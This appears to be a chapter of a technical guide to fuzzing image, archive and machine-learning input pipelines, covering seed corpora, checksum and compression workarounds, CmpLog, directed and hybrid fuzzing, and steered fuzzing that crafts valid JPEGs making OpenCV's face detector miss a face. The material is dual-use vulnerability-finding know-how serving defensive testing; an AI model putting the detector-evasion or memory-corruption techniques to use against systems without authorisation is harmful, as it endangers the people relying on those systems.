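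Newer models need less guidance. In the zlib campaign, Trail of Bits, a security firm working with OpenAI, gave GPT-5.5-Cyber a class of bugs to look for but did not tell it to use fuzzing. The model chose fuzzing on the grounds that rereading such well-reviewed code would be a waste of effort. Within a day, it wrote harnesses for about a dozen entry points and found several bugs, which the firm was still disclosing privately in July 2026. Trail of Bits estimates that the same work would have taken a skilled researcher weeks.

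The firm attributes much of the campaign's value to strict rules about which crashes to report. Early on, the model found a crash that occurred only if the calling program didn't supply a function that zlib needed. Real programs are extremely unlikely to omit it, so the model recorded the crash as unreachable and continued searching. GitHub now offers a fuzzing workflow for the open-source security agent it introduced in *Community-powered security with AI*, so developers can try this approach without building their own system.

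## Building the seed corpus

A fuzzer's first mutants closely resemble its seeds, so the seeds largely determine which code it reaches in the first hours. If every seed is an ordinary JPEG, the code for progressive JPEGs stays untested until a lucky series of mutations produces one. Security researcher Mateusz Jurczyk noted in 2016 that seeds also supply structures that coverage feedback rarely produces on its own, such as correct headers and the trees used for decompression.

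### Starting from nothing

In *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), Zalewski gave AFL a text file containing only the word "hello" and ran it on djpeg, a small JPEG decoder. Within about a millisecond, AFL had found that the hexadecimal value FF in the first byte reached a new branch, and soon afterwards that D8 in the second byte reached more code. All JPEG files start with these two bytes. Over several hundred million runs, AFL assembled the remaining markers and tables in the same way. The first complete picture, a blank grey image 3 pixels wide and 784 pixels tall, appeared after about six hours on eight processor cores. AFL then used it as a seed and quickly produced more varied pictures.

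Newer fuzzers still cover much less code when they start without a seed, and any image editor can make a good one in a second. In *FrameShift*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2025) ran AFL++ on libjpeg-turbo ten times for 48 hours each. It averaged 950 edges from an empty corpus and 2,367 from a single good JPEG.

Zalewski expected PNG to be harder to fuzz than JPEG, because a PNG decoder compares several bytes at once. Those comparisons matter less today. With a dictionary and comparison feedback, AFL++ reached 1,860 edges in libpng from an empty corpus and 1,963 from a seed.

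### How many seeds to use

In *Seed Selection for Successful Fuzzing*, Herrera, Gunadi and colleagues (2021) compared ways of choosing seeds in experiments that took more than 33 CPU-years. They crawled the web for 72 hours for each file type and collected 2.9 million files in 14 formats. About a million remained after they removed exact duplicates and files over 300 KiB. They then fuzzed parsers for images, audio, documents and text from several starting points, including a nearly empty file, the whole collection, and a reduced collection without redundant files. Because fuzzing results vary so much by chance, they ran each combination of parser and starting point 30 times, for 18 hours each time.

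The table shows some of the results with AFL. Coverage is the average share of the program's code regions that the fuzzer reached. AFL's afl-cmin tool produced the reduced collections.

| Library | Files collected | Files after reduction | Coverage, nearly empty seed | Coverage, all files | Coverage, reduced files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| libpng | 66,512 | 172 | 15.3% | 28.7% | 30.0% |
| libtiff | 99,955 | 115 | 35.1% | 44.4% | 46.1% |
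| libjpeg-turbo | 120,000 | 93 | 18.6% | 16.3% | 20.5% |
| Poppler (PDF) | 99,986 | 2,273 | 1.5% | 36.0% | 41.1% |

On libjpeg-turbo, the full collection did worse than the nearly empty seed because the fuzzer has to run every seed before it can concentrate on mutating them. Guetzli, a JPEG compressor, was an extreme case. AFL completed only 0.84 runs per second with the full collection, so after 18 hours it had not run all 120,000 seeds even once. It never found Guetzli's bug with that collection, but it did with every reduced one.

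Fuzzing from the nearly empty seed also found 41 bugs, and for 21 of them no other starting point was faster. One was an infinite loop in libtiff, caused by a list of image directories that links back to itself. Fuzzing found it in 11 of 30 trials from the nearly empty seed, but at most once from each reduced collection. Herrera and colleagues suspect that mutations usually break the directories in a valid TIFF, while a fuzzer that starts without any directories can build a malformed list from scratch. They recommend a short extra campaign from an empty seed to find shallow bugs, but not as a substitute for a proper corpus.

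*Selecting Initial Seeds for Better JVM Fuzzing* (2024) also found that the choice of subset matters. On Java virtual machines, carefully selected seeds beat the full set, while a random subset could do worse.

### Removing redundant files

Corpus reduction keeps a small set of files that together cover everything the whole collection covers. Suppose three files cover these edges:

- File A covers edges 1, 2, 3 and 4.
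- File B covers edges 1, 2 and 5.
- File C covers edges 3, 4 and 6.

A simple method repeatedly takes the file that adds the most new edges until every edge is covered. It would take A first, then B for edge 5 and C for edge 6, even though B and C alone cover every edge. Finding the smallest set is hard in general, but Herrera and colleagues' tool, OptiMin, found it in 141 seconds on average. OptiMin kept 33 of the 66,512 PNG files, compared with 172 for afl-cmin, which also distinguishes how often each edge ran. The choice of tool made no statistically significant difference to the bugs found or the code covered.

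Large public corpora are often highly redundant. The OSS-Fuzz corpus for Suricata, a network intrusion detector, had 62,726 files. Herrera and colleagues removed exact duplicates, leaving 31,234, and afl-cmin then reduced these to 145.

The corpus grows again during fuzzing, so *RandSet* (2026) repeats the reduction whenever the fuzzer chooses what to mutate. It picks a different random subset each time so the fuzzer doesn't keep returning to the same files. Its developers have built it into AFL++, LibAFL and Centipede.

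### One small file for each feature

A big collection can still lack variety. Herrera and colleagues had 120,000 JPEGs for PHP's parser of EXIF data (the camera details stored in a photograph), but only two remained after they removed the files that added no coverage. Listing a format's features and making one small file for each usually works better.

| Format | Seeds to include | Why they reach different code |
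|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Baseline, greyscale, progressive | A progressive file stores the picture in several passes, which the decoder must combine |
| PNG | Palette, 16-bit, interlaced | Pixels in a palette PNG are positions in a colour table |
| TIFF | Strips, tiles, each compression method | Tiles have their own offsets, sizes and padding |
| WebP | Lossy, lossless, animated | Each animation frame has its own size and position |
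| ZIP | Stored, and each compression method | Each method has its own decompressor |

Conversion tools can generate many of the seed files. The Fuzzing Project, an effort to find bugs in free software, used ImageMagick to convert a PNG of a few pixels to every format that ImageMagick can both read and write. Fuzzing from these files exposed a heap buffer overflow in the PICT code and an out-of-bounds read in the PSD code, although others had already fuzzed ImageMagick more thoroughly.

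The parser's own test suite and old bug reports are also good sources. Some of the seeds supplied with Magma, a benchmark that puts known bugs back into real programs, were regression files, which developers keep to check that an old bug has not returned. Three of these files triggered PHP's EXIF bugs before the fuzzer had changed them, which is a good reason to include such files in a seed corpus. They are a problem only in experiments that test whether fuzzing could have found a bug without help. A contaminated seed spoiled one such experiment on libwebp.

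Teams that publish their corpus should be more careful with files from the web. Jurczyk warns of licensing problems and suggests that creating every file from scratch may be safest.

After collecting the files, the tester runs `afl-cmin` to remove redundant ones. `afl-tmin` then shortens each remaining file while preserving the program's execution path. The AFL++ documentation strongly recommends running `afl-cmin` but calls `afl-tmin` optional because it is slow.

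The tester can also supply a dictionary, a list of byte sequences that have a meaning in the format. The fuzzer inserts these sequences whole instead of having to find them by chance. Zalewski's *AFL dictionary for JPEG images* is mostly a list of two-byte markers. One of them, FF C0, begins a baseline picture, and another, FF C2, begins a progressive one, so replacing one with the other can make the decoder run different code. AFL++ includes dictionaries for common formats and can generate one during compilation from the constants in a program. AFL also tries to extract keywords from the seeds, but according to its manual this works less well than a supplied dictionary.

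### Why small files matter

Each mutation changes only a small part of a file. In a large file, most mutations change data such as pixels, which rarely affect the parser's decisions. AFL++'s *Perf Tips* illustrates this with a bug that appears only if the fuzzer flips one particular bit. If the file has *n* bytes and each run flips one random bit, the chance of flipping the right one within 1,000 runs is 1 − (1 − 1/(8*n*))^1000. The table adds a 3-megabyte photograph to the three file sizes in that example.

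| File size | Mutations per byte in 1,000 runs | Chance of hitting the bit | Runs needed to flip every bit once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bytes | 10 | 71% | 800 |
| 1 kB | 1 | 11% | About 8,000 |
| 10 kB | 0.1 | 1% | About 80,000 |
| 3 MB | 0.0003 | 0.004% | About 24 million |

Large files also take longer to decode. The AFL++ documentation estimates that the 10 kB file could make fuzzing about 500 times less efficient than the 100-byte file, once this slowdown is included. It recommends using a 16 by 16 pixel image. Android's *Choosing initial test cases* suggests keeping seeds under 1 kB and using several only if they are functionally different, because fifty holiday photos test much the same code as one.

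### Checksums

Many file formats contain checksums, numbers calculated from the data so that a program can detect damage. A PNG file consists of chunks, each with a length, a type, some data and a CRC-32 checksum. If the fuzzer changes the data at random, the old checksum matches the new data about once in 4.3 billion tries, or once every 25 days at 2,000 runs per second. Flipping a single bit never produces a match, because CRC-32 detects every single-bit error. The parser therefore rejects almost every mutant before running the code that uses the data.

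The simplest remedy is to switch off the check in the test build:

```c
#ifndef FUZZING_BUILD_MODE_UNSAFE_FOR_PRODUCTION
    if (crc32(0, data, size) != stored_crc)
        return BAD_CHECKSUM;
#endif
```

AFL++'s compilers automatically define the macro `FUZZING_BUILD_MODE_UNSAFE_FOR_PRODUCTION`, which removes the checksum check from the fuzzing build but leaves it in the normal build. A file that crashes the fuzzing build usually has a wrong checksum, so the normal build will reject it. The tester has to correct the checksum before deciding whether the bug is real.

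Alternatively, a custom mutator can recalculate the checksum after each change. Crash files then reproduce the crash in the normal program without repair, but somebody has to write code that locates the checksums. The mutator should also leave some checksums wrong, or the fuzzer will never test how the parser handles them.

### Compressed layers

Compression causes a similar problem. Deflate, the compression method used in PNG, gzip and most ZIP files, represents common bytes with short bit codes and repeated passages with references to earlier data. One flipped bit can shift the boundaries of all the codes after it. The decompressor then either reports an error or produces garbage, so the parser for the decompressed data rarely receives a small, meaningful change.

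Suppose a dataset is a .tar.gz file containing one five-byte label file. The tar header stores the file's name, its size and a checksum, which is the sum of the header's bytes. Gzip compresses the whole archive and appends a CRC-32 and the uncompressed length. Suppose the tar parser also has a bug that occurs only when the size in the header is larger than the amount of data in the archive. To trigger it, the fuzzer could change the size field from 00000000005 to 00000070005, which means 28,677 bytes because tar writes numbers in base eight.

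Mutating the .tar.gz file directly will almost never produce that one-character change, because the compressed data would have to decode to the same archive with only that digit changed, and both checksums would have to match.

To remove the outer gzip layer, the tester decompresses the seed and writes a harness that passes plain tar data to the tar parser, with header checksum verification switched off. The archive is 2,048 bytes long, so there are 522,240 ways to change one byte. At 2,000 runs per second, the fuzzer could try them all in under five minutes. When an archive causes a crash, the tester corrects its header checksum, compresses it with gzip and tries it on the normal program. The gzip decompressor needs its own harness because this one bypasses it.

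**Repacking after mutation.** The tester keeps the whole program and writes a custom mutator, following an example from LLVM that decompresses, mutates and recompresses its input. For the tar archive, it would work like this:

1. Decompress the .tar.gz file. If that fails, use a small valid archive instead.
2. Let the fuzzer mutate the tar data. In this case it changes a 0 in the size field to a 7.
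3. Recalculate the header checksum. If the sum was 5,000, it is now 5,007.
4. Compress the archive again, which also produces a new CRC-32 and length.
5. Run the unmodified program on the result.

Repacking slows every run, but it tests how the decompressor and the tar parser work together. For example, it can reveal a bug in how the program handles an archive that ends partway through a file. Since every mutant is valid gzip, the decompressor still needs a harness that gives it damaged data. For a pipeline that reads many archives, it makes sense to spend most of the fuzzing time on plain tar data and run a smaller campaign with repacking.

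### Length fields and structure-aware mutation

Even without checksums and compression, a fuzzer has trouble keeping a file valid when it makes part of it longer or shorter, because the length fields no longer match. Green and colleagues tested this on Microsoft's reference software for security chips, whose command messages have three length fields that must agree with each other and with the data. They gave five fuzzers a valid message and ran each fuzzer ten times for 48 hours. None produced a message with changed lengths that passed all three checks.

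Structure-aware mutation avoids this by changing a file according to its format. FrameShift, the tool that Green and colleagues built, works out the length fields by experiment:

1. It increases a number in the file and checks whether coverage drops by more than 5%. If so, the number might be a length.
2. It inserts the same number of bytes at likely places in the file.
3. If this restores at least a fifth of the lost coverage, it records the number as a length field and notes which data it describes.
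4. In later mutations, it updates the field whenever that data grows or shrinks.

With FrameShift, AFL++ found 14 messages with new lengths that passed all the checks, and LibAFL found 8. FrameShift increased coverage by an average of 6% across 16 programs. On libjpeg-turbo, it raised AFL++'s coverage from 950 to 1,739 edges with an empty corpus but made almost no difference with a good seed. It reduced coverage on three programs, including the font library FreeType, where it spent too much time analysing a corpus of tens of thousands of files. FrameShift is therefore most useful for binary formats when the tester has few seeds.

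When the format is known, a programmer can describe it by hand. Android developers did this for PNG because checksums and encoded lengths were slowing down their fuzzer, according to OmniROM's *Use structure aware fuzzing for pngs*. The fuzzer mutates a structured description of the image, and a converter turns each description into a PNG file with suitable chunks and compressed data. The developers kept a separate ordinary fuzzer for other formats because the converter produces only PNGs.

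A description like this also limits what the fuzzer can find. In Android's *png proto fuzzer example*, the converter names every colour profile "xyz", so the fuzzer cannot find bugs in how a decoder handles long names. It also limits width and height to 4,096 pixels, which can hide integer overflows, just as a tight pixel limit in a harness can. Running an ordinary byte-level fuzzer on some of the generated files would reach some of the inputs that the description excludes.

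### The MP4 generator for GStreamer

A generator creates files from scratch instead of changing existing ones. GitHub's *Uncovering GStreamer secrets* describes one for GStreamer, the multimedia framework included with many Linux desktops. Ordinary video files make poor seeds because they are often many megabytes long and difficult to shorten. An MP4 file consists of nested boxes, each of which begins with its own size. If a 20-byte box is inside a 60-byte box that is inside a 100-byte box, removing 10 bytes from the innermost one means changing all three sizes.

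The researcher wrote a C++ program that builds files in four steps:

1. It creates a random tree, in which each node will become a box.
2. It gives each node a random type from the lists of types that GStreamer recognises. Nodes with children receive container types, such as `trak` for a track, and the others receive data types.
3. It adds 4 to 16 bytes of filler to each data box, plus any minimum that the type requires. The fuzzer can later overwrite the filler without changing the file's length.
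4. It calculates the sizes from the innermost boxes outwards.

The resulting files are small and have consistent sizes, but their boxes appear in combinations that no video editor would produce. The researcher generated about 4 million of them and used the same method for MKV, another video format. The project found 29 vulnerabilities in GStreamer, most of them in the MP4 and MKV code. The rest were in other formats, so the total doesn't measure the generator alone. The researcher credits the generator with some of the most interesting finds, which fuzzing had previously missed.

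Four million seeds is far more than Herrera and colleagues would recommend based on their experiments. At 2,000 runs per second, a fuzzer needs 33 minutes to run each file once, which is acceptable. At 10 runs per second, it needs more than four and a half days, so a tester with a slow parser should reduce the collection before fuzzing.

### Seeds from neural networks and language models

Between 2017 and 2019, several research groups trained neural networks to produce seeds or guide mutations. Learn&Fuzz (2017), one of the best known, trained a network on objects from PDF files and used it to generate new ones. The paper describes a conflict between learning and fuzzing, because a network that learns a format well produces correct files, while a fuzzer also needs incorrect ones. Such systems needed sample files and training for each format. Language models have made most of that work unnecessary,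 because their training already covers common formats and they can write programs that produce files in them.

General language models are a poor choice for writing images or videos directly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Cost and Comprehensive Non-textual Input Fuzzing with LLM-Synthesized Input Generators*, calculated that generating a million images at ten seconds each would take 115 days. Their system, G²Fuzz, uses the model to write short Python scripts that generate the files. One script might use an imaging library to create a TIFF with LZW compression, a feature that earlier structure-aware fuzzers failed to produce. AFL++ then mutates the resulting files, and G²Fuzz requests new scripts from the model only when coverage stops growing.

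G²Fuzz covered more code than AFL++ on most of the programs tested and found ten new bugs, three of which received CVEs. With GPT-3.5, a day of fuzzing cost less than 20 cents in model fees. The main weakness was a lack of variety. When the researchers asked for 100 JPEG generators that were as different as possible, many of the resulting images were repeats.

*ELFuzz* (2025) also uses a language model to write input generators. *Fuzzwise* (2025) aims to produce a small initial corpus directly, and compares this approach on Java and Python programs with generating random seeds and then reducing them.

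GPT-3.5 is very weak by 2026 standards. The model in Trail of Bits' zlib campaign wrote whole harnesses by itself, so a current agent can probably write the generator scripts, check the coverage report for missing features and add seeds for them. The scripts still depend on existing libraries, which mostly write correct files and often support fewer variants than the decoder reads. The tester therefore needs old regression files for cases that no library will write, and the fuzzer's mutations to produce damaged files.

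## Steering the fuzzer toward feature extraction and wrong results

Good seeds let a fuzzer reach most parts of a decoder, but some code runs only under conditions that random changes rarely satisfy. Extra feedback can guide the fuzzer to that code. A tester can also change the oracle so that the fuzzer searches for wrong results, such as a missed face, instead of memory errors.

### Comparison feedback

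A PNG decoder uses each chunk's four-letter type to decide how to read the chunk. Suppose the seeds contain a text chunk (`tEXt`) but no colour profile (`iCCP`). If the decoder compares all four bytes at once, the fuzzer may need 4.3 billion guesses to produce `iCCP`. With separate feedback on each byte, it needs at most 256 guesses per byte, or 1,024 in total.

AFL++ has an option called laf-intel that provides this feedback by splitting each large comparison into single-byte comparisons during compilation, so every correct byte opens a new edge. It also splits text comparisons if the compiler knows one of the two strings. In *AFL++*, Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues (2020) describe an experimental mode that does the same for floating-point numbers, which are common in video decoders.

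libFuzzer's value profile works on bits instead. At each comparison, it counts how many bits differ between the two values and treats a count it has not seen there before as new coverage. The fuzzer can therefore correct the marker one bit at a time. If half of the 32 bits start out wrong, this takes about 108 random bit flips on average. LLVM leaves the value profile off by default because it can halve the fuzzer's speed and make the corpus several times larger.

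| Feedback | Guesses needed for a four-byte marker |
|---|---|
| None | Up to 4.3 billion |
| One byte at a time (laf-intel) | Up to 1,024 |
| One bit at a time (value profile) | About 108 on average |
| The expected value itself (CmpLog) | A few |

These figures assume that the fuzzer changes only the marker. In a 1,000-byte file, it also has to find the right position, so the byte-by-byte method needs about a million guesses. At 2,000 runs per second, that takes less than nine minutes.

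AFL++'s CmpLog needs the fewest guesses because it reads the expected value from the running program. It is based on RedQueen, a fuzzer by Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues (2019), in *REDQUEEN*, who noticed that programs often compare bytes from the input directly with the value they expect. The method has four steps:

1. Replace as many bytes of the file as possible with random ones without changing its coverage. Image files may contain thousands of zeros, and this step makes it easier to see which bytes reach which comparison.
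2. Run the program once and record both sides of every comparison.
3. If one side appears in the file, overwrite it with the other side. Here, the fuzzer finds `tEXt` in the file and replaces it with `iCCP`. It also tries the bytes in reverse order, and values one higher and one lower in case the program checks for "less than" or "greater than".
4. Run the new file and keep it if it reaches new code.

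RedQueen can handle checksums in a similar way. It disables a check that looks like a checksum, continues fuzzing, and later repairs the checksum in each interesting file. If the repair fails, it restores the check.

CmpLog requires a second build of the program, but the slow recorded run happens only once for each new file in the corpus. According to AFL++'s guide, CmpLog is usually better than laf-intel, provided the program does not transform the data before comparing it. Decompression is such a transformation, which is another reason to fuzz decompressed data separately. For most binary formats, CmpLog is worth turning on from the start. If several fuzzers share a corpus, using CmpLog in one or two of them is enough.

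The other techniques in this section need more caution. Fioraldi and colleagues found that every method they tested helped on some programs and hurt on others, so a short trial with and without a method is more informative than its published average.

### Context-sensitive and value coverage

Edge coverage does not distinguish between different uses of the same code. Suppose a TIFF decoder uses the same small function to read 16-bit numbers for both the image size and the colour table. Once the fuzzer has covered every edge in that function while reading the image size, reaching those edges from the colour table code does not count as new coverage.

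Context-sensitive coverage also records the function's callers. In the coverage map described earlier, AFL++ combines the two block numbers with a third number calculated from the functions on the call stack, so the same edge gets a different entry for each chain of callers. N-gram coverage instead combines the current block with several previous ones, so it can also distinguish different orders of execution within one function.

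Both methods fill the map quickly. A copy of the AFL++ documentation in Android's source code recommends a map of at least 262,144 entries for context-sensitive coverage, four times the size of AFL's original map. It also describes a lighter version that records only one function instead of the whole call stack. A later version of AFL++ added a way to record callers without collisions.

AFL++'s guide calls these methods less effective most of the time, although the project's *README.llvm.md* notes that N-gram coverage has proven effective despite its large map. GitHub recommends context-sensitive coverage only after ordinary code coverage exceeds 90%, and considers 60% context-sensitive coverage a very good result. These views are compatible because the extra detail slows down a fuzzer that still has plenty of new code to find, and helps more once ordinary coverage has stopped growing.

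Even a complete record of edges and callers can miss a bug that depends on a particular number. GitHub gives the example of a web server that calculates a size like this:

```c
size = content_length / (2 * 2156 - padding);
```

If the client sets the padding to 4312, the program divides by zero. The fuzzer ran this function 1,910 times and covered all of the function's code without finding the bug. CmpLog does not help because there is no comparison, only a division.

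Value coverage rewards the fuzzer for trying different values of a variable. The tester adds code that takes a different branch for each range of values, or bucket. Suppose the padding is a two-byte number, the value 4312 triggers the bug, and the tester divides the 65,536 possible values into 256 equal buckets. The fuzzer needs at most 256 guesses for the first byte to reach the right bucket, 4096 to 4351, then at most 256 for the second byte to trigger the bug. Without buckets, it might need all 65,536.

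Each variable can add hundreds of files to the corpus, so GitHub recommends value coverage only for variables that the input controls directly and that are used in risky operations. In an image decoder, good candidates are the width, height, number of channels and bytes per row. Clang can also trace divisions automatically and pass the values to libFuzzer's value profile. That would catch this bug, but the tester can limit the tracing to certain files or functions, not to single variables.

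### Directed fuzzing

When an update to an image library changes forty lines of its tile decoder, a fuzzer should concentrate on those lines. The easiest way to do this is to instrument only the relevant source files or functions, which AFL++ supports through a list of names. The fuzzer then gets no coverage feedback from any other code, including the code that leads to the chosen part, so this works best when the seeds already reach it.

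Directed fuzzing measures how close each input comes to the chosen code, called the target, and spends more time on the closest ones. Böhme, Pham and colleagues (2017), in *Directed Greybox Fuzzing*, built a version of AFL called AFLGo that calculates most of the distances during compilation:

1. The distance of a function is the number of calls between it and the target function. With two targets at distances *a* and *b*, AFLGo uses 1 ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*b*). A function at distances 1 and 3 gets 0.75, and one at distances 2 and 2 gets 1. The formula therefore favours functions close to one target, whereas an ordinary average would rate both at 2.
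2. A target block has distance 0. A block that calls a function leading to the target gets 10 times that function's distance. For the other blocks in the same function, AFLGo adds the number of jumps to such a call. A block two jumps before a call with distance 10 therefore gets 12.
3. The distance of an input is the average over the blocks it ran. An input that ran blocks with distances 12, 11 and 10 gets 11.

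AFLGo starts like ordinary AFL and gradually shifts its effort toward inputs closer to the target code, over a period chosen by the tester. It doesn't favour these inputs from the start because the shortest route to the target may be impossible. By the end, the closest input gets up to 32 times its usual number of mutants, and the most distant gets as little as one thirty-second.

AFLGo reached chosen places in libpng 3 to 11 times faster than AFL, and in GNU Binutils, a set of programming tools, 1.5 to 2 times faster. When Böhme and colleagues aimed it at the change that introduced Heartbleed, a serious memory bug in OpenSSL, it found the bug in 19 minutes on average. However, libFuzzer's manual refers to a tutorial in which libFuzzer finds Heartbleed in one second. The tutorial probably uses a harness that leads almost straight to the bug, so a narrower harness may be worth writing before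 trying directed fuzzing.

The main weakness is that distance is a poor measure of how hard a block is to reach. A block directly behind a checksum test may be only one jump away, yet almost no mutant reaches it. *BullsEye* (2026) describes AFLGo's measure as purely structural for this reason. *AFLGopher* (2025) tries to correct this by predicting how hard each condition is to satisfy, and it reached its targets faster than earlier directed fuzzers. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) points out that AFLGo's distances also stay fixed during fuzzing, regardless of what the fuzzer discovers.

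The preparation can also be slow. *Binary-level Directed Fuzzing for Use-After-Free Vulnerabilities* reports that AFLGo took nearly two hours to compile and instrument one small program. *Beyond Imprecise Distance Metrics* (2025) counts this time as part of the search, because testers often use directed fuzzing on code changes and must repeat the analysis after each one.

Directed fuzzing is worth this overhead when the tester already knows where to look. Besides checking changed code, Böhme and colleagues suggest using it to reproduce a crash from a list of function calls, or to test a warning from a tool that analyses source code. It is less useful for a first campaign on a decoder, when nobody knows where the bugs are.

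### Hybrid fuzzing

Some conditions depend on a calculation. For example, a decoder might accept a header only if seven times one field plus another equals 30,000. CmpLog records the comparison between the sum and 30,000, but the sum does not appear in the file, so there are no matching bytes to replace.

Symbolic execution can solve this. It treats the input bytes as unknowns, collects the conditions along a path through the program, and uses a constraint solver to find values that satisfy them all. Here, the solver might return 4,285 and 5. But the number of possible paths grows very quickly, and solving the conditions takes much longer than running the program.

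Hybrid fuzzing uses a fuzzer to generate most inputs and symbolic execution to get past conditions the fuzzer struggles to satisfy. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) describes an early example called Driller, in which the fuzzer AFL runs until it stops finding new behaviour. A symbolic engine then calculates an input that passes one of the conditions blocking AFL, and AFL continues from that input.

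The symbolic engine commonly cannot track how data changes inside uninstrumented libraries. An image pipeline makes many calls to such libraries, for example to zlib. *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes a large automated bug-finding system, reports this problem in existing hybrid fuzzers. The system's developers used a language model to write descriptions of the uninstrumented functions.

Simpler methods often achieve more. On GNU Binutils, RedQueen reached the same coverage 5 to 5,000 times faster than two tools that need more computation, including the symbolic execution engine KLEE. But the methods also complement each other. Böhme and colleagues reached up to 42% more targets with AFLGo and a symbolic tool together than with either alone. Hybrid fuzzing makes sense if CmpLog is already on and the coverage report still shows an important branch that no input has passed. If there are only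 one or two such branches, writing a seed for each by hand is usually quicker.

### Turning a missed face into a crash

These methods all help a fuzzer reach code, but the fuzzer still reports only crashes, sanitizer errors, timeouts and excessive memory use. If a decoder turns half a photograph grey, the program continues normally and the model gives a wrong answer. Stevens and colleagues developed steered fuzzing to find such failures. Their slides express the idea in three lines, which crash the program if the result is the one an attacker wants.

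They tested it on OpenCV's face detector, starting with a head-and-shoulders photograph in which the detector found a face. The sketch below follows their method.

```cpp
signal(SIGSEGV, exit_normally);      // hide crashes in the decoder
cv::Mat image = cv::imdecode(file, cv::IMREAD_COLOR);
signal(SIGSEGV, SIG_DFL);            // count crashes again
if (image.empty())
    return 0;                        // the decoder rejected the file
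detector.detectMultiScale(image, faces);
if (faces.empty())
    abort();                         // report the missed face as a crash
```

The first line installs a handler that ends the program normally if the decoder accesses forbidden memory. Without it, AFL would report many ordinary decoder crashes along with the missed faces. The check for an empty image, which is not part of the published method, prevents a file that OpenCV rejects from counting as a photograph without a face.

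The handler suits AFL, which uses a new process for each run, but not libFuzzer, which treats an exit as a failure. It also hides only errors that cause a crash. If the decoder silently overwrites memory and the detector then misses the face, the fuzzer reports a wrong result although the cause is a memory bug. The tester should therefore run every reported file through a normal harness with AddressSanitizer.

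After 10.1 million mutations, AFL produced a JPEG that OpenCV displayed incorrectly and could not find a face in. Google Photos displayed the same file as a recognisable portrait. The JPEG was valid, and Pillow could load it. The researchers repeated the experiment and produced such images in all five trials.

The search may take a long time because the detector has to run on every mutant. At the 20 runs per second assumed earlier for a decoder and a model together, 10.1 million runs would take almost six days. The decoder alone, at 2,000 runs per second, would take 84 minutes.

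### How this differs from an adversarial example

An adversarial example also makes a model give a wrong answer, but the decoder works correctly. The attacker makes small changes to the pixels that push the picture across the boundary the model has learned between, say, a panda and a gibbon. To find these changes, the attacker usually needs access to the model, a similar model, or the target model's answers to many queries.

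The OpenCV file instead exploits an error in how the decoder renders the image. The model receives a damaged picture, for which "no face" may be a reasonable answer. Retraining the model would not fix the decoder. Stevens and colleagues emphasise that the attack works on the first attempt and needs no queries to the target's model.

The rendering error is independent of the model, but its effect depends on which part of the picture is missing and how well the model works without it. During the search, AFL ran a face detector on every mutant and kept the first files on which the detector failed. A different detector might still recognise the face if enough of it remains.

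### The other checks and the seven bugs

The researchers also tested Malheur, a program that sorts reports on malicious software into groups of similar samples. Malheur stores the numbers describing each sample as a row in a feature matrix. Because of a memory bug, a damaged archive could make Malheur write to the wrong place in memory. The researchers added a check that crashed the program if such a write landed inside the matrix, so AFL could search for files that caused the crash.

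The result was potentially more serious than a missed face, because one file could change the values stored for samples that the attacker had not supplied. However, the researchers turned off address randomisation, a standard defence that places data at unpredictable locations in memory. On an ordinary system, an attacker would also have to locate the matrix. The experiment showed that the corruption could change the clusters, but not that an attack would work reliably in practice.

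Another check tested for lost precision. Malheur calculates some values with about 16 significant digits and stores them with about seven. The researchers made the program crash if the two versions differed by more than a chosen amount, but they found no difference that put a sample in the wrong group. This result may mean little, because the published check uses the C function `abs`, which works on whole numbers and turns any difference smaller than 1 into 0. If the researchers ran the check in that form, it could not have detected the tiny differences they were looking for.

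They found a similar bug in scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library, by reading the source code, because AFL did not work with Python. NumPy can store a mixed list of numbers as general Python objects, which hides the type of each number from scikit-learn's checks. Very large whole numbers may then lose precision when the library converts them to floating point, so that 9,007,199,254,740,993, for example, becomes 9,007,199,254,740,992. With suitable training data, these rounding errors changed the coefficients of a linear regression and therefore its predictions. Atheris could test for them today.

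The table lists all seven bugs. The three memory errors with a CVE appear among the decoder and archive bugs later.

| Software | Bug | Possible effect | Exploited by the researchers | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | Memory error | Code execution | Yes | Yes |
| OpenCV | Memory error | Denial of service | Yes | Yes |
| OpenCV | Wrong rendering of some JPEGs | Missed face | Yes | No |
| libarchive, used by Malheur | Memory error | Code execution | Yes | Yes |
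| Malheur | Write to the wrong memory | Wrong clusters | Yes | No |
| Malheur | Lost precision | Wrong clusters | No | No |
| scikit-learn | Lost precision | Wrong predictions | Yes | No |

The rendering bug is the best evidence for steered fuzzing, because the file caused no crash that an ordinary fuzzer could have reported. Ordinary fuzzing can find the memory errors, and the scikit-learn bug came from reading code, so the total should not be counted as seven successes for steered fuzzing.

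None of the bugs that only changed results received a CVE, and maintainers declined to fix many of them. A tester who reports such a bug may have to explain why an incorrect image matters for security.

### Separating decoder bugs from model errors

Steered fuzzing depends on what the tester chooses to check. A check for missing faces will not catch a decoder that swaps red and blue if the detector still finds the face. The tester also needs a seed with a known correct answer and a place to insert the check. Stevens and colleagues assume access to the source code. A harness around the finished program may be enough to check the final answer, but checking an intermediate result such as the feature matrix normally requires the source.

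It is harder to decide whether a reported file reveals a bug. A fuzzer may damage the compressed data so badly that no decoder could recover the face, or it may make a small change that a person would ignore but that causes the model to fail. In both cases, the detector finds no face and the program crashes, as it was written to do, even though the decoder worked correctly.

Stevens and colleagues viewed the picture in other programs, which is practical for a few files but not for thousands. A tester can automate the comparison by decoding each reported file with a second library and running the same detector on both decoded pictures.

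| Are the two pictures the same? | Is there a face in the second picture? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The mutation removed the face, or the model failed |
| No | Yes | One decoder is wrong, or the two follow different rules |
| No | No | Unclear, so a person should look at the file |

The tester can also build this comparison into the harness, so that it crashes only when the detector finds a face in the second picture but not in the first. That removes most false alarms, but each run has to use two decoders and run the detector twice. The harness can save computation by comparing the pictures first and running the detector only if they differ.

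### Comparing two decoders

Differential fuzzing can find decoder bugs without running the detector, which saves compute. It feeds the same file to two decoders and reports any disagreement. This oracle works for all kinds of images and does not require a known answer. It also works for other parsers. *PickleFuzzer* (2026), for example, compares implementations of pickle, Python's format for saving objects.

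A harness for two image decoders could work as follows:

1. Decode the file with both libraries.
2. If both reject it, stop. If only one does, save the file in a separate folder, because this often means only that one library supports more variants of the format.
3. Convert both pictures to the same layout. OpenCV stores colours in the order blue, green, red and by default rotates photographs according to their metadata, while Pillow uses red, green, blue and leaves the rotation to the program.
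4. If the width or height still differs, crash.
5. Compare the pixels and crash if they differ too much.

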